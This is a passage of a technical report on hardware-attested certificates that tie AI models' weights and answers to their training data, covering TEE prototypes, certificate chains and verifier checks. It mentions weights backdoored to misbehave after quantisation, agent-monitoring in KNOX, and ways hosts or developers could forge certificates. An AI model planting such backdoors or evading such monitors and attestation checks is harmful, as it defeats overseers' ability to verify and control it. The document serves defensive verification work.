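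When training ends, the program copies the weights back into the virtual machine and hashes them before writing them to disk, where the host could alter them. At an assumed 2 gigabytes per second, one core takes 70 seconds to hash the example model's 140 gigabytes. If the program splits the weights into pieces, hashes them in parallel and then hashes the list of results, 64 cores finish in about one second. The certificate must specify how the weights were split, or a verifier with the same weights will compute a different hash. The PAL\*M prototype was slower than the assumed rate, taking about 27 seconds to hash a 15-gigabyte model. At that speed, one core would need a little over four minutes for 140 gigabytes, which is still negligible compared with an 11-day training run.

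The program then assembles everything that the signature has to cover:

report data = H(operation, challenge, H(dataset), H(configuration), H(architecture), H(tokenizer), H(weights), GPU report)

The outer hash is needed because the data field in a TDX report holds only 64 bytes. The developer sends the full list with the certificate so a verifier can recompute the hash. In ordinary attestation, the verifier supplies a random number as the challenge, which shows that the report is new. Some readers of a training certificate may become customers or regulators only after the run, too late to supply that number, so Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest deriving the challenge from a timestamp.

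Signing takes two steps. First, the processor produces a local report containing the data field and the measurements of the virtual machine, together with a code computed using a key inside the processor. Only the same processor can check this code. Second, a separate Intel enclave on the machine has the processor check the code, then signs the report with a key that Intel has certified, so that anyone can verify it. The untrusted host carries the report to the enclave, but if the host changes anything, the code will no longer match.

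A certificate may also need to state how much computation the run used. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, but they are meant for debugging and are accessible to firmware interfaces. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode turns off NVIDIA's tools for tracing and timing work on the GPU, because detailed timings could leak secrets. For now, the practical source for this number is the training program's own count.

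### AICert: recording a run without isolating it

AICert, the first of three prototypes, relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) rather than a TEE. A TPM is a security component in most servers that stores measurements in a set of registers. Aguirre and Millet presented AICert in July 2024 as a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and the startup Mithril Security. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* describes the process. As the machine starts, the TPM records its firmware and operating system, which come from a fixed image that anyone can audit. AICert then downloads the base model and the training data and hashes them into register 14. After fine-tuning, it hashes the new weights into register 8, and the TPM signs the contents of the registers.

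A TPM records which software has loaded but does not isolate it. If the host's administrator changes the virtual machine's memory during training, the TPM's registers stay the same. AICert also ran on Azure with Microsoft's virtual TPM, so a verifier has to trust Microsoft as well. The GPU provided no report of its own. Aguirre and Millet named Azure's confidential GPUs as the next step and acknowledged that nobody outside the project had audited AICert. AICert worked only for fine-tuning on data that anyone could download.

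The choice of hash function is another weakness. Mithril Security tells users to check the input hashes themselves and lists SHA-1 hashes for some of the files. Since 2017, researchers have been able to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A developer who prepared such a pair could train on one file and show the verifier the other.

### Laminator: training small models inside an enclave

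Duddu and colleagues' system, Laminator, runs the training itself inside a TEE. It uses Intel's older SGX technology, which protects a single program, called an enclave, rather than a whole virtual machine. A compatibility layer called Gramine lets ordinary Python programs run in an enclave. Gramine hashes the training script, the machine-learning library PyTorch and the other program files in advance, and these hashes form part of the enclave's measurement. The host can store the files on its own disk, but if it swaps one, the hash check fails.

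The enclave loads the dataset, the architecture and the training configuration, trains the model and issues a certificate that Duddu and colleagues call a proof of training. Its hardware-backed signature binds the hashes of those three inputs to the hash of the model. They tested it on six small classifiers. The smallest had 12,290 parameters and predicted people's incomes from about 24,000 census records. Training it took 11 seconds, and hashing and attestation added 35 milliseconds, or 0.32%. The largest had 14.7 million parameters and classified photographs by whether the person was under 30. Training it took almost 11 hours, and certification added 1.4 seconds.

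These percentages compare Laminator with the same job run in the same enclave without hashing or attestation, so they exclude any overhead from SGX itself. They also look small partly because training was so slow. Without a GPU, a model with fewer than two million parameters took two and a half days to learn to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

### PAL\*M: adding the GPU

Chantasantitam and colleagues built PAL\*M to remove Laminator's two main limits, the lack of a GPU and the need to fit the dataset into protected memory. Their prototype used one H100 GPU and a confidential virtual machine with 32 virtual cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on a collection of books. They also fine-tuned three larger models on about 52,000 instructions and answers using LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. PAL\*M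 treats fine-tuning as a separate operation, whose certificate must include the hash of the starting model.

The table gives times for datasets that stay on the untrusted disk and so need multiset hashing. Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits, does not use a dataset in this test. The evaluation uses MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects.

| Operation | Model | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Increase |
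|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | GPT-2 | 401 min | 425 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning | Gemma 3 4B | 362 min | 370 min | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Phi-4-Mini (3.8B) | 168 min | 170 min | 1.4% |
| Quantization | Llama 3.1 8B | 774 s | 813 s | 5.1% |
| Evaluation | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 12.6% |
| Conversations, 50 questions in all | Llama 3.1 8B | 227 s | 256 s | 12.8% |
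| A single answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |

The increases are relative to the time without PAL\*M. Chantasantitam and colleagues mostly express the extra time as a share of the total, which gives smaller percentages. They put the overhead for common operations below 11%, but by this measure it is 11.2% for the evaluation and 11.4% for the conversations. As with Laminator, the baseline is a machine already in confidential mode.

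The increase is smaller for fine-tuning because each record needs more computation. Computation takes 311 milliseconds per record for fine-tuning Llama and 43 for training GPT-2, while the hash takes about 2.4 in both cases. If the dataset fits into protected memory, the increase is very small even for GPT-2, at about three seconds over almost seven hours of training. Producing the reports from the processor and the GPU takes about one second in either case.

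The researchers also checked the protocol with the Tamarin prover, a program that searches every possible sequence of messages for one that breaks a stated security goal. The simulated attacker controls the network, the disk and the host software, but cannot break hashes or signatures. Tamarin confirmed that the attacker cannot learn the signing keys, forge an acceptable certificate, or have one accepted for inputs or outputs other than those of the actual run. The checks covered datasets in memory and on disk, with both public and secret outputs, and took less than three minutes of total computing time.

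This is good evidence that the sequence of messages is sound, but it does not cover everything a verifier relies on. The proof treats training as an abstract function, so it would still hold if the actual Python code had a bug. It treats the virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit and leaves out the case where the host reassigns the GPU. It also assumes that the program requests records in numerical order, so the same set of records always produces the same trained model. In a real run with shuffled data, that holds only if the certificate fixes the order. Physical and side-channel attacks are outside the scope of PAL\*M.

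### One certificate for thousands of accelerators

With eight accelerators in each host, the example run needs 2,048 hosts, each with its own confidential virtual machine. Most commonly, groups of accelerators work on different records, then average their corrections so that every copy of the model changes identically. No machine carries out the whole computation, so it is less obvious which machine should sign for it. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training for future work. They expect each node to certify its part of the dataset. The multiset hashes can then be combined into one for the whole dataset.

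Every host could sign a record of every update. VerifiableFL, which Chantasantitam and colleagues discuss, does something similar for federated learning, where separate organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant's protected environment produces signed evidence of its input and output data.

A large run, however, requires many signatures. Suppose that each update in the example covers 4,096 records, or 16.8 million tokens. The run then consists of about 894,000 updates, each lasting just over a second, and the hosts would produce 1.8 billion signatures. If each signature needed new hardware reports at about a second apiece, the run could take twice as long. Signing is faster if each host uses a session key that its hardware attests to once, although a verifier would still have to check all 1.8 billion signatures. When Duddu and colleagues tried session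 keys for single answers, signing took less than 5 milliseconds, compared with 23 to 32 for a new hardware report.

The hosts can avoid most of this by checking one another before the run and accepting data only from machines that passed. A workable protocol might have each virtual machine check its eight GPUs, generate a key pair, and put the public key and the GPU reports into the data field of its own report. A coordinator, which is also a confidential virtual machine running measured code, checks all 2,048 reports and arranges them in a Merkle tree. The tree's root identifies the roster of machines allowed to take part. The hosts then use the keys on the roster to open encrypted connections to one another.

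During training, each host hashes the records it reads. At the end, it hashes its share of the weights and sends both results to the coordinator. The coordinator combines them and requests a single hardware report:

report data = H(operation, challenge, roster, H(dataset), H(configuration), H(weights))

A verifier can accept this one signature for the whole cluster because the measured code on every host rejects data from machines outside the roster. If the reports and certificates from one host take 50 kilobytes, the full roster comes to about 100 megabytes, which is small enough to hand over in full, although the certificate needs only the 32-byte root.

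The protocol fails if a single host on the roster is compromised. The protocol averages corrections from 2,048 hosts, but each host can send a correction of any size. A compromised host can therefore shift the average by any amount by sending a correction 2,048 times that amount. Capping each host's contribution would limit the damage, but it would also change how the model trains. Chantasantitam and colleagues list corrupted nodes among the unsolved problems in certifying distributed training.

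### Protecting the links between chips

The same problem arises if someone can alter data moving between accelerators. Within a host, NVIDIA's GPUs exchange data over fast direct links called NVLink. NVIDIA's first confidential-computing software for the H100 allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode, Protected PCIe, allowed several but encrypted only their connection to the processor. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA left NVLink unencrypted for speed. Anyone able to tap those links could read or change the corrections passing between GPUs, and the certificate would not reveal it.

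The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink too. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai published measurements from a host with eight B200s. They ran each job twice on the same machine, once in an ordinary virtual machine and once with TDX and confidential GPU mode. With 16-bit numbers, a 41-billion-parameter model took 13.95 seconds per update in the ordinary virtual machine and 15.8 seconds with both protections on, an increase of 13%. With 8-bit numbers, the increase was 24%. A model of about 43 billion parameters that uses only part of its network for each token took 11% longer.

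Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs; the arithmetic did not slow down. NVLink lost between 10% and 18% of its bandwidth, depending on how software used it, and small transfers took about four times as long. Confidential mode also blocks a feature that lets the switch between GPUs send the same data to several of them at once.

Laminator and PAL\*M both measure their overhead against a confidential machine, so a developer has to add the overhead of confidential computing to theirs. An overhead of 13% would lengthen the example run by about a day and a half and add 570,000 chip-hours.

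These measurements cover a single host, but a large run also depends on traffic between hosts. Normally, a network card reads and writes GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this, so data must pass from the GPU to its host's processor, across the network to another host's processor, and then to the second GPU. Both ends of this route use the encrypted PCIe link, which is limited to about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training.

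A rough estimate suggests that encrypting traffic between hosts could slow training far more than encrypting NVLink. If each host holds one copy of the example model, divided among its eight GPUs, each GPU has 17.5 gigabytes of corrections to average with its counterparts in other hosts. The standard method sends and receives about twice that amount, or 35 gigabytes, per update. At 10 gigabytes per second, this takes at least 3.5 seconds, while the computation takes just over one. The 11-day run would then take at least 36 days. Developers can reduce the traffic by using larger batches or by spreading each copy of the model over several hosts, but they would have to design the run around the encrypted link.

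A new standard called TDISP would remove this bottleneck by letting a virtual machine bring a GPU and a network card inside its protected boundary, so the two could exchange data directly. Linux received initial support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in February 2026, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested that June did not yet support TDISP.

All of these measurements used NVIDIA GPUs, but the processor can come from another company. Gu and colleagues ran their H100 with AMD's counterpart to TDX. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect PAL\*M to work with any processor and accelerator that can each attest to their state. A developer using Google's TPUs or AMD's GPUs would therefore need those companies to provide equivalent features: a certified device key, signed reports with published reference values, and encrypted links between chips.

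### Restarts and replaced machines

If an accelerator fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 16,384 loses one about every 2.7 hours, or roughly a hundred during the example run. After a failure, the developer usually replaces the host and resumes from the last checkpoint. The replacement has to pass the same checks as the original machines before joining, and its report changes the roster. The certificate therefore has to cover a series of rosters and record which part of the run each one applies to.

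Checkpoints matter more because they are stored on a disk that the host controls. A checkpoint must include the optimizer state as well as the weights for training to resume exactly. With a common choice of number formats, this takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 980 gigabytes for the example model. Hashing it on one core would take about eight minutes, but if each of the 2,048 hosts stores and hashes its own share, hashing takes about a quarter of a second.

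The coordinator can then treat the run as a chain of segments and sign a record for each one:

segment = Sign(key; roster, H(starting checkpoint), H(records read), H(new checkpoint))

When training resumes, the program hashes the checkpoint as it loads and rejects it unless an earlier segment ended with the same hash. The host can still supply an older genuine checkpoint, and developers sometimes go back to one deliberately after training becomes unstable. In either case, the new segment records the checkpoint it started from, so the verifier can see where the run went back and which segments led to the final weights.

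Returning to an earlier checkpoint also affects the dataset hash. The program may reread millions of records that it already read in the abandoned segment, and a multiset hash that counted them twice would not match the reference value. Each checkpoint should include the running value of the multiset hash, the program's position in the data, and the state of its random-number generator. The checkpoint's hash must cover these as well, because otherwise the host could change the position and make the program skip part of the dataset.

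## Linking later stages and single outputs back to the training data

A training certificate covers one run, but a deployed model has usually been through several. After pretraining the example model on 15 trillion tokens, its developer might fine-tune it on conversations, train it further with reinforcement learning, average its weights with those of a related model, and compress the result to run on fewer chips. Each step changes the hash of the weights, so tracing an answer back to the training data requires a certificate for every step in between.

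### Certificates as a graph

Each certified computation can be a node in a graph. An arrow joins two nodes when an output hash in one certificate equals an input hash in the other, as with the steps of data preparation. A model's history can include these nodes:

| Node | Inputs that the certificate has to identify | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Token sequences, configuration, initial weights | Weights |
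| Fine-tuning | Starting weights, example conversations | Weights |
| Reinforcement learning | Starting weights, prompts, and the model or program that scores the answers | Weights |
| Merging | Two or more sets of weights and their proportions | Weights |
| Quantisation | Weights, method, and any sample data used to tune it | Smaller weights |
| Evaluation | Weights, test questions, scoring program | A score |
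| Deployment | Weights, serving program, standing instructions | A key for signing answers |

Merging gives a model two or more parents, and a verifier who wants to identify all its training data has to trace every parent's lineage. Reinforcement learning also adds ancestors. The model writes part of its training text during the run, so no complete dataset exists beforehand. The certificate has to identify whatever generates and scores that text, and if the scorer is another language model, that model has its own training history.

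An evaluation produces no new weights, and its score applies only to the weights named in its certificate. If the developer fine-tunes the model afterwards, the score is for an earlier version of the product.

Two certificates connect only if their programs split and hash the weights the same way. If they don't, a program in a TEE can link the certificates by reading the weights once and signing both hashes, as PAL\*M does for datasets.

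### A chain of four certificates

Suppose a customer wants to trace one answer from the example model. The provider supplies four certificates, with hashes shortened here to two characters:

| Certificate | Input hashes | Output hash |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Documents 3f | Token sequences a1 |
| Pretraining | Token sequences a1 | Weights 7c |
| Fine-tuning | Weights 7c, conversations e4 | Weights b9 |
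| Answer | Weights b9, question 52 | Answer d0 |

The customer hashes the question and answer, gets 52 and d0, and follows the certificates back to the training data. Model b9 produced the answer. A fine-tuning run made b9 from model 7c and conversations e4. Model 7c was trained on sequences a1, which a preparation program made from documents 3f. If 3f is the root of a Merkle tree, a newspaper can ask for proof that its article was among the documents, although the preparation program may have filtered the article out before training.

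Without the fine-tuning certificate, the customer still knows that b9 produced the answer and that 7c came from the documents, but can no longer conclude that the two models are related. Model b9 could be another company's model that was never trained on the documents, or a descendant of 7c that was also trained on an archive the developer had promised to leave out. The certificates therefore no longer support any claim about b9's training data or total computation, though an evaluation of b9 itself would still hold. If the customer could inspect both sets of weights, a close resemblance would suggest that one model came from the other, but the customer still wouldn't know what data the developer used in between.

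Without the preparation certificate, the customer can trace the answer to the token sequences but not to the original documents. Without the pretraining certificate, the history stops at 7c, a model of unknown origin. Without the answer certificate, the customer has a well-documented model but no evidence that it produced the answer.

### Auditing a graph of training steps

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) builds such a graph automatically for federated learning. In each round, every participating organisation trains the shared model on its own data and adds random noise to the result to protect the privacy of the people in the data. A central party averages the results and sends out the next model. Each task runs in its own protected environment, which signs a record of the task's code and the hashes of its inputs and outputs.

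An auditor's program discards records with invalid signatures, draws an arrow wherever one record's output matches another's input, and compares the graph with the one that the agreed procedure should produce. If an organisation skips the step that adds noise, an arrow runs straight from training to averaging. If the central party ignores someone's contribution, an expected arrow is missing. If a participant alters a model in transit, the graph contains an input with no source, and if a participant changes datasets between rounds, the dataset hashes differ. The auditor also checks every program against a list of approved code.

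The protected environments are "exclaves", a design proposed by Guo and colleagues that stops outsiders from changing the code or data but lets the machine's owner read all of it. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in a separate security processor. An ordinary TEE, by contrast, often keeps secret keys in its memory, and researchers have repeatedly extracted such secrets through side channels, such as patterns of timing or memory access. An attacker with a stolen key can sign false records. Exclaves suit a developer certifying its own run, since it already has the data and the weights. A developer who rents machines and wants to hide its weights from the cloud company would still need an ordinary TEE.

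Nobody has yet built a full exclave. On AMD's current chips, a confidential virtual machine holds a secret that protects its messages to the security processor. Guo and colleagues would replace this secret with a page of memory that only the virtual machine and the security processor can access, but that requires changes to AMD's firmware. Their prototype instead uses a virtual TPM, a piece of software that runs inside the confidential virtual machine with more privileges than the training program. The virtual TPM's signing key is therefore in the kind of memory that the full design keeps free of secrets. The prototype gives a fair idea of the overhead but does not test the promised resistance to leaks.

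Training GPT-2 with four participants, each using an H100, was almost 10% slower than on ordinary virtual machines. Confidential virtual machines alone accounted for about 4%. Across six small models, the slowdown ranged from 5% to 11%. Signing a record took 4 milliseconds, and hashing a gigabyte took 687 milliseconds. In a simulated audit of 100 participants over 1,000 rounds, checking the signatures and building the graph took 19 seconds, and the records took up 162 megabytes.

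These overheads would not hold for a graph with a node for every update of the example run. Each record includes a hash of the whole model, and at the measured speed, computing it would take 1.5 seconds even on 64 cores. An update lasts just over one second, whereas federated rounds are much longer. For a large run, one node for each segment between checkpoints is more realistic.

### Signed records without hardware

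Software developers already attach signed histories to the files they publish. SLSA and in-toto are two formats for recording how software was built, and *Model Weight Registry* explains that both tie the record to the file's hash. OpenSSF, an industry body for open-source software security, has a similar format for AI models. NVIDIA, which uses this format, says that one signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files, including the tokenizer and configuration, along with optional metadata.

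To check such a signature, the verifier names the person or organisation they expect to have signed, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* demonstrates. The software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, then hashes the files again and compares the results. This detects changes made to the files after signing and identifies the signer, but it does not show how the signer made the model. OpenSSF hopes to add metadata on training data sources and the hardware used, but these entries would still be the signer's own claims.

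*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) extends this approach from the dataset to the answer. It uses separate records for the dataset, the weights, any quantised copy, the deployment and each answer, and each record contains the hash of the one before it. The provider signs every record with its own keys, but only the deployment record includes a report from the hardware. A developer could therefore run the stated model in a genuine TEE and link it to a dataset it was not trained on. The proposal, an individual draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, expired in October 2026. It relies on P-256 signatures, which Valsorda suspects are no longer safe.

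Company signatures and hardware certificates can still be used together, since both identify models by hash. The certificate can show which program produced the weights, while the signature shows that the company released them and takes responsibility for statements about licences or consent that hardware cannot check.

### What an output certificate signs

The last certificate in the chain covers a single answer:

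**Output certificate = Sign(key; nonce, H(input), H(output), H(weights), H(sampling settings), runtime measurement)**

The customer supplies a random number, the *nonce*, as the challenge. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, points out that this convinces only the party who chose the number. An auditor a year later cannot tell when the customer chose it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) therefore adds a timestamp from an outside authority.

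*H(input)*, the hash of the whole input, has to cover the provider's system prompt, so a customer who doesn't know that prompt cannot recompute the hash. The grant-evaluation design signs separate hashes of the applicant's submission and of the full input, so applicants can at least check their own part. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) makes the system prompt a separate signed item. A customer can then check that the prompt has not changed since the last answer, or that it matches one an auditor has read.

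*H(output)* should cover the text that the customer receives. If a filter outside the TEE rewrites the answer, the hashes will not match. Many services send text as the model writes it. Sharif's draft handles this by sending the signature last, so the customer reads the answer before they can check it.

*H(weights)* links the answer to the training certificates. Rehashing the weights for every question caused most of PAL\*M's delay on single answers. A server can avoid this by hashing the weights once when it loads them, if nothing can change them afterwards. Tsyrulnikov adds that the hash identifies the stored files but not the exact arithmetic, since the serving software may convert the weights to fewer bits or use other shortcuts.

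The *sampling settings* control how the program chooses each token from the model's probabilities. They include the random seed and the temperature, which determines how often the program picks unlikely tokens. A customer can reject a certificate with unexpected settings, but usually cannot check the settings by running the question again, because accelerators do not reliably repeat a calculation bit for bit.

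The *runtime measurement* identifies the serving program. Hardware usually reports it when the program starts, along with the public half of the session key the program uses to sign answers. Tsyrulnikov requires that the program sign nothing else with this key, so that no other message can pass for a certificate. As with training, someone must have reviewed the program for the hashes to show that the model produced this output from this input.

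### Systems that bind an answer and systems that protect it

Laminator signs the input, model and output together, but it runs on the CPU, without a GPU. AIR defines a common format for this kind of record, usually under a kilobyte. The format includes hashes of the request, response and model, and an optional nonce. It leaves sampling settings, separate hashes for system prompts, and records of retrieval and tools to a future version. AIR is an individual IETF draft, and its July 2026 version expires in January 2027 unless Tsyrulnikov renews it.

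AIR receipts also cover only the processor's side, so a receipt from a server with an H100 is no evidence that the GPU was in confidential mode. On Intel's TDX, even the measurements that identify the application are optional, so a verifier has to require them. AIR's signature algorithm, Ed25519, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve, so Valsorda's worry about P-256 may apply to it too.

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, certify whole tasks carried out by AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a command line. For every model call, KNOX signs the hashes of the weights, input and output, along with evidence from the GPU. One model plans which tools the task requires, and a monitor blocks any call that departs from the plan. KNOX adds each event to a running hash:

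new value = H(old value, event number, H(event))

A single hardware report at the end covers the final value and the shape of any branches where several agents worked in parallel. Removing or reordering an event would change the result. The report took about 4 milliseconds and each signature about 0.1 milliseconds. Total overhead stayed below 1% relative to running the agents in a TEE.

In tests with simulated tools, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan. KNOX also uses a language model to judge whether a disclosure of personal data breaks privacy law. This judge caught every forbidden disclosure by two of the tested models but only 81.8% of those by the third. The certificate shows which judge was used and its answer, but the answer may be wrong.

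Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) instead describes how to keep a user's data secret from the provider and a model's weights secret from whoever hosts them. Before sending anything, the user checks the TEE's attestation report and encrypts the question so that only the program inside the TEE can read it. This gives the user good reason to trust the connection, but the reference design does not include a signature on each answer, so the user has nothing to show a court or regulator. The program is also a general loader that can run many models, so its measurement does not reveal which one answered.

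| System | Signs each answer | Evidence from the GPU | Covers tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Yes | No GPU | No |
| AIR (Tsyrulnikov) | Yes | No | No |
| KNOX (Duddu and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference design (Pattern Labs and Anthropic) | No; protects data and weights | Depends on the accelerator | No |

So far these are prototypes and proposals. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed each answer in a way that tied it to a specific model version and its training data.

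### Certifying answers from a busy service

A commercial server processes many customers' questions in one batch. The program has to match each answer with the right question and give each customer a certificate that reveals nothing about the others. Signing is unlikely to be the bottleneck, because at KNOX's speed one core could sign about 10,000 answers per second. If it were, the server could put 1,024 answers in a Merkle tree and sign only the root. Each customer would then need ten extra hashes, or 320 bytes. Batching makes answers harder to reproduce, because the other questions in a batch can affect how the accelerator rounds its results.

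Providers may also route easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. A certificate that names only the product wouldn't show which model answered, so it has to contain that model's hash. A customer who has paid for the large model can then reject any other hash. If several models contribute to an answer, the certificate has to include all their hashes, and a verifier has to trace each model's training separately. When one model is spread over several machines, the certificate has to cover every machine, as in training.

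Quantisation gives a model a new hash even when its behaviour barely changes. Storing the example model at four bits per weight shrinks it from 140 gigabytes to 35, and the new hash has no visible connection to the old one. A quantisation certificate links them by identifying the original weights, the program and the result. Sharif would also record the size of the rounding errors in each layer so a verifier could notice suspicious changes.

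A smaller model can be unsafe even when it is correctly linked to the original. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared weights that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after quantisation, with a success rate of 88.7%. A certificate could correctly show that an approved program had quantised such a model. Safety evaluations should therefore run on the quantised copy that customers use, and the evaluation certificates should contain that copy's hash.

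Retrieval weakens the connection between an answer and the training data. Many services search a database or the web and add the results to the model's input. A fact in the answer may then come from a document that isn't listed in any training certificate. The output certificate can include hashes of the retrieved documents, but it cannot show whether the model relied on them or on what it learned in training.

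Tools are a further problem because they often run on someone else's computer. KNOX hashes what a tool returns, which establishes what the model read but not whether it was true. If the tool is itself a language model, it could return its own output certificate, and the graph would continue through it. For long conversations, Tsyrulnikov suggests that a later version of AIR could include the hash of the previous receipt, so that nobody could remove a turn from the middle unnoticed.

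### Releasing weights only to approved programs

A provider that can issue output certificates can also run the same weights on another machine that signs nothing. One way to prevent this is to encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved programs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the steps:

1. The program starts in a TEE and generates a temporary key pair.
2. It sends the key service an attestation report that contains the temporary public key.
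3. The key service checks the report, then encrypts the key for the weights with that public key.
4. The program recovers the key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

If the service releases the decryption key only to programs that sign every answer, anyone who runs the encrypted model will produce output certificates. But someone with an unencrypted copy could run the model without producing them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a developer who trains outside a TEE starts with such a copy. The developer can destroy it, but outsiders would have trouble confirming that no backup survived. Alternatively, the program that trains the model and signs its training certificate could encrypt the weights before they leave the TEE.

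Who controls the key service also matters. If a cloud company runs it, an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can run the service on its own machine, but then must build it securely and check attestation reports correctly. Under either arrangement, the developer could still release the key to any program. To prevent this, a regulator would need the service to run in a TEE, with release rules that the developer could not change alone.

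In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published a format for such rules, the Weight Custody Manifest, for developers who let customers run a confidential model on their own machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar exchange, in which the key service first sends a single-use challenge. The processor, and the GPU where the rules require it, must include this challenge in their reports. The service also checks whether anyone has revoked the certificates behind those reports.

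The public demonstration runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary Python process, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder key, so it does not test any of this on real hardware. The accompanying 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip GPU signature verification. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers.

Anyone using the format will also need release decisions that still work after software updates and expired authorisations, as the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* discusses. Even a routine update gives the serving program a new measurement, so the key service will refuse it the key until the developer approves the new version. Withdrawing approval takes effect more slowly, because a program that already has the key can continue until it next has to request it, unless its own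 code makes it stop sooner.

The key service relies on the same signatures as every other certificate in the chain. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from a genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. In the second case, the service would send the key for the weights to an unprotected machine.

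## Checking a certificate

The key service that releases a model's weights checks an attestation report automatically, moments after the chip signs it. Checking a training certificate takes a customer or regulator more work, because the run may have ended months ago and someone also has to judge whether the training program does what the developer claims.

### Who supplies what

Much of what a verifier needs comes from other parties. The IETF's *RFC 9334*, a general architecture for remote attestation, gives each of them a role:

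| Role | What it supplies | In the example run |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: signed measurements and hashes | The developer's protected machines |
| Endorser | Assurance that the device is genuine and signs evidence securely | The makers of the processors and GPUs |
| Reference value provider | The measurements to expect | The chip makers for firmware, and whoever builds the training program |
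| Verifier owner | The rules for judging the evidence | A regulator |
| Verifier | A signed result | An auditing firm |
| Relying party | The decision to accept or refuse | A customer buying the model |

One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a regulator that does its own checks is both verifier and relying party. When the roles are separate, the developer can have an auditor examine the evidence once and then show the signed result to every customer, as a traveller shows a passport. Customers then don't need to understand each chip maker's formats, but they depend on an auditor the developer chose. A customer who doesn't want to depend on that auditor can send the raw evidence to a verifier it chooses, an arrangement the RFC compares to an employer's background check.

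Chip makers publish reference values for firmware, but the expected hash of the training program may come from the developer. If the verifier accepts that hash without checking it, a match shows only that the developer ran the program it said it ran.

### Checking the hardware

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public record of how these checks go wrong. It describes an audit of Private Processing, a Meta service that summarises WhatsApp messages with a language model inside confidential virtual machines. In February 2025, before the service launched, six consultants from Trail of Bits found 28 problems and rated eight as high severity. Private Processing does not certify training, but the WhatsApp app has to check the same kind of attestation report before it sends the service any messages.

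The verifier first checks the report's signature and follows the chain of certificates to its own copy of the chip maker's root certificate. It should also note which algorithms the signatures use. The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes servers that generate keys for their connections using P-256, the curve that Valsorda suspects is no longer safe.

A valid chain shows that the key belongs to a genuine chip, but not whose chip it is. During the audit, the WhatsApp app accepted any genuine AMD processor, even though signing keys extracted from some AMD chips were freely available online. A verifier can guard against this by accepting only chips on a list, ideally one that the developer submitted before the run. Meta now publishes hashes of its chips' certificates in an outside log. Hess and colleagues consider this a partial fix, because outsiders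 still cannot confirm that nobody has tampered with those chips.

Next, the verifier checks whether the maker has revoked any certificate in the chain. For an old run, today's revocation list matters more than the list from the day of signing, because the maker may have learned after that day that a key had leaked.

The report also has to be fresh. The WhatsApp app originally sent no random number for the server to include in its report. An attacker could have bought an AMD machine, started Meta's genuine software on it and extracted the connection key with a single physical attack. The attacker could then have used that key and the old report on an ordinary server to impersonate the service indefinitely. Meta's servers now put a random number from each new connection into the report.

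The verifier of a training certificate usually gets involved too late to send a random number. The IETF describes two alternatives: a timestamp from a trustworthy clock, or an "epoch ID", a value that a third party periodically sends to everyone. Many TEEs have no clock of their own and must rely on one that the host controls. A developer could instead include a newly published random value in the first record of the run and, at the end, record the certificate's hash in a public log. The first record must then have been created after the random value was published, and the certificate before its hash was logged.

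Debugging must be off, because it can let the host read or change protected memory. AMD's reports also list other permissions, such as whether the host may attach external memory devices that make tampering easier. The WhatsApp app checked the debugging setting but failed to check several others. Meta has only partly fixed this, because its version of Linux did not support the remaining restrictions.

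The verifier next checks the firmware version. The audit found that the app read this version from the attestation report, where compromised firmware can write any number. AMD's certificate for the chip's signing key is a better source. Each chip derives that key from a built-in secret and the firmware version, and firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but not for newer ones. Because the certificate includes the version, old firmware cannot produce a report that verifies as coming from a newer version. The app now compares the version in the certificate with the one in the report and rejects versions below a fixed minimum.

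Gloria Z argues that once a patch is out, verifiers should immediately treat earlier versions as insecure. A live service can install the patch and issue a new report, but a finished training run can't, so its certificate has to be judged by when the flaw became public. Suppose a public log recorded the certificate in March and researchers published the flaw in July. To forge the certificate, the developer would have had to know about the flaw by March. Without the log entry, the developer could have kept an unpatched machine and forged the certificate in August.

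### Checking the software, GPUs and data

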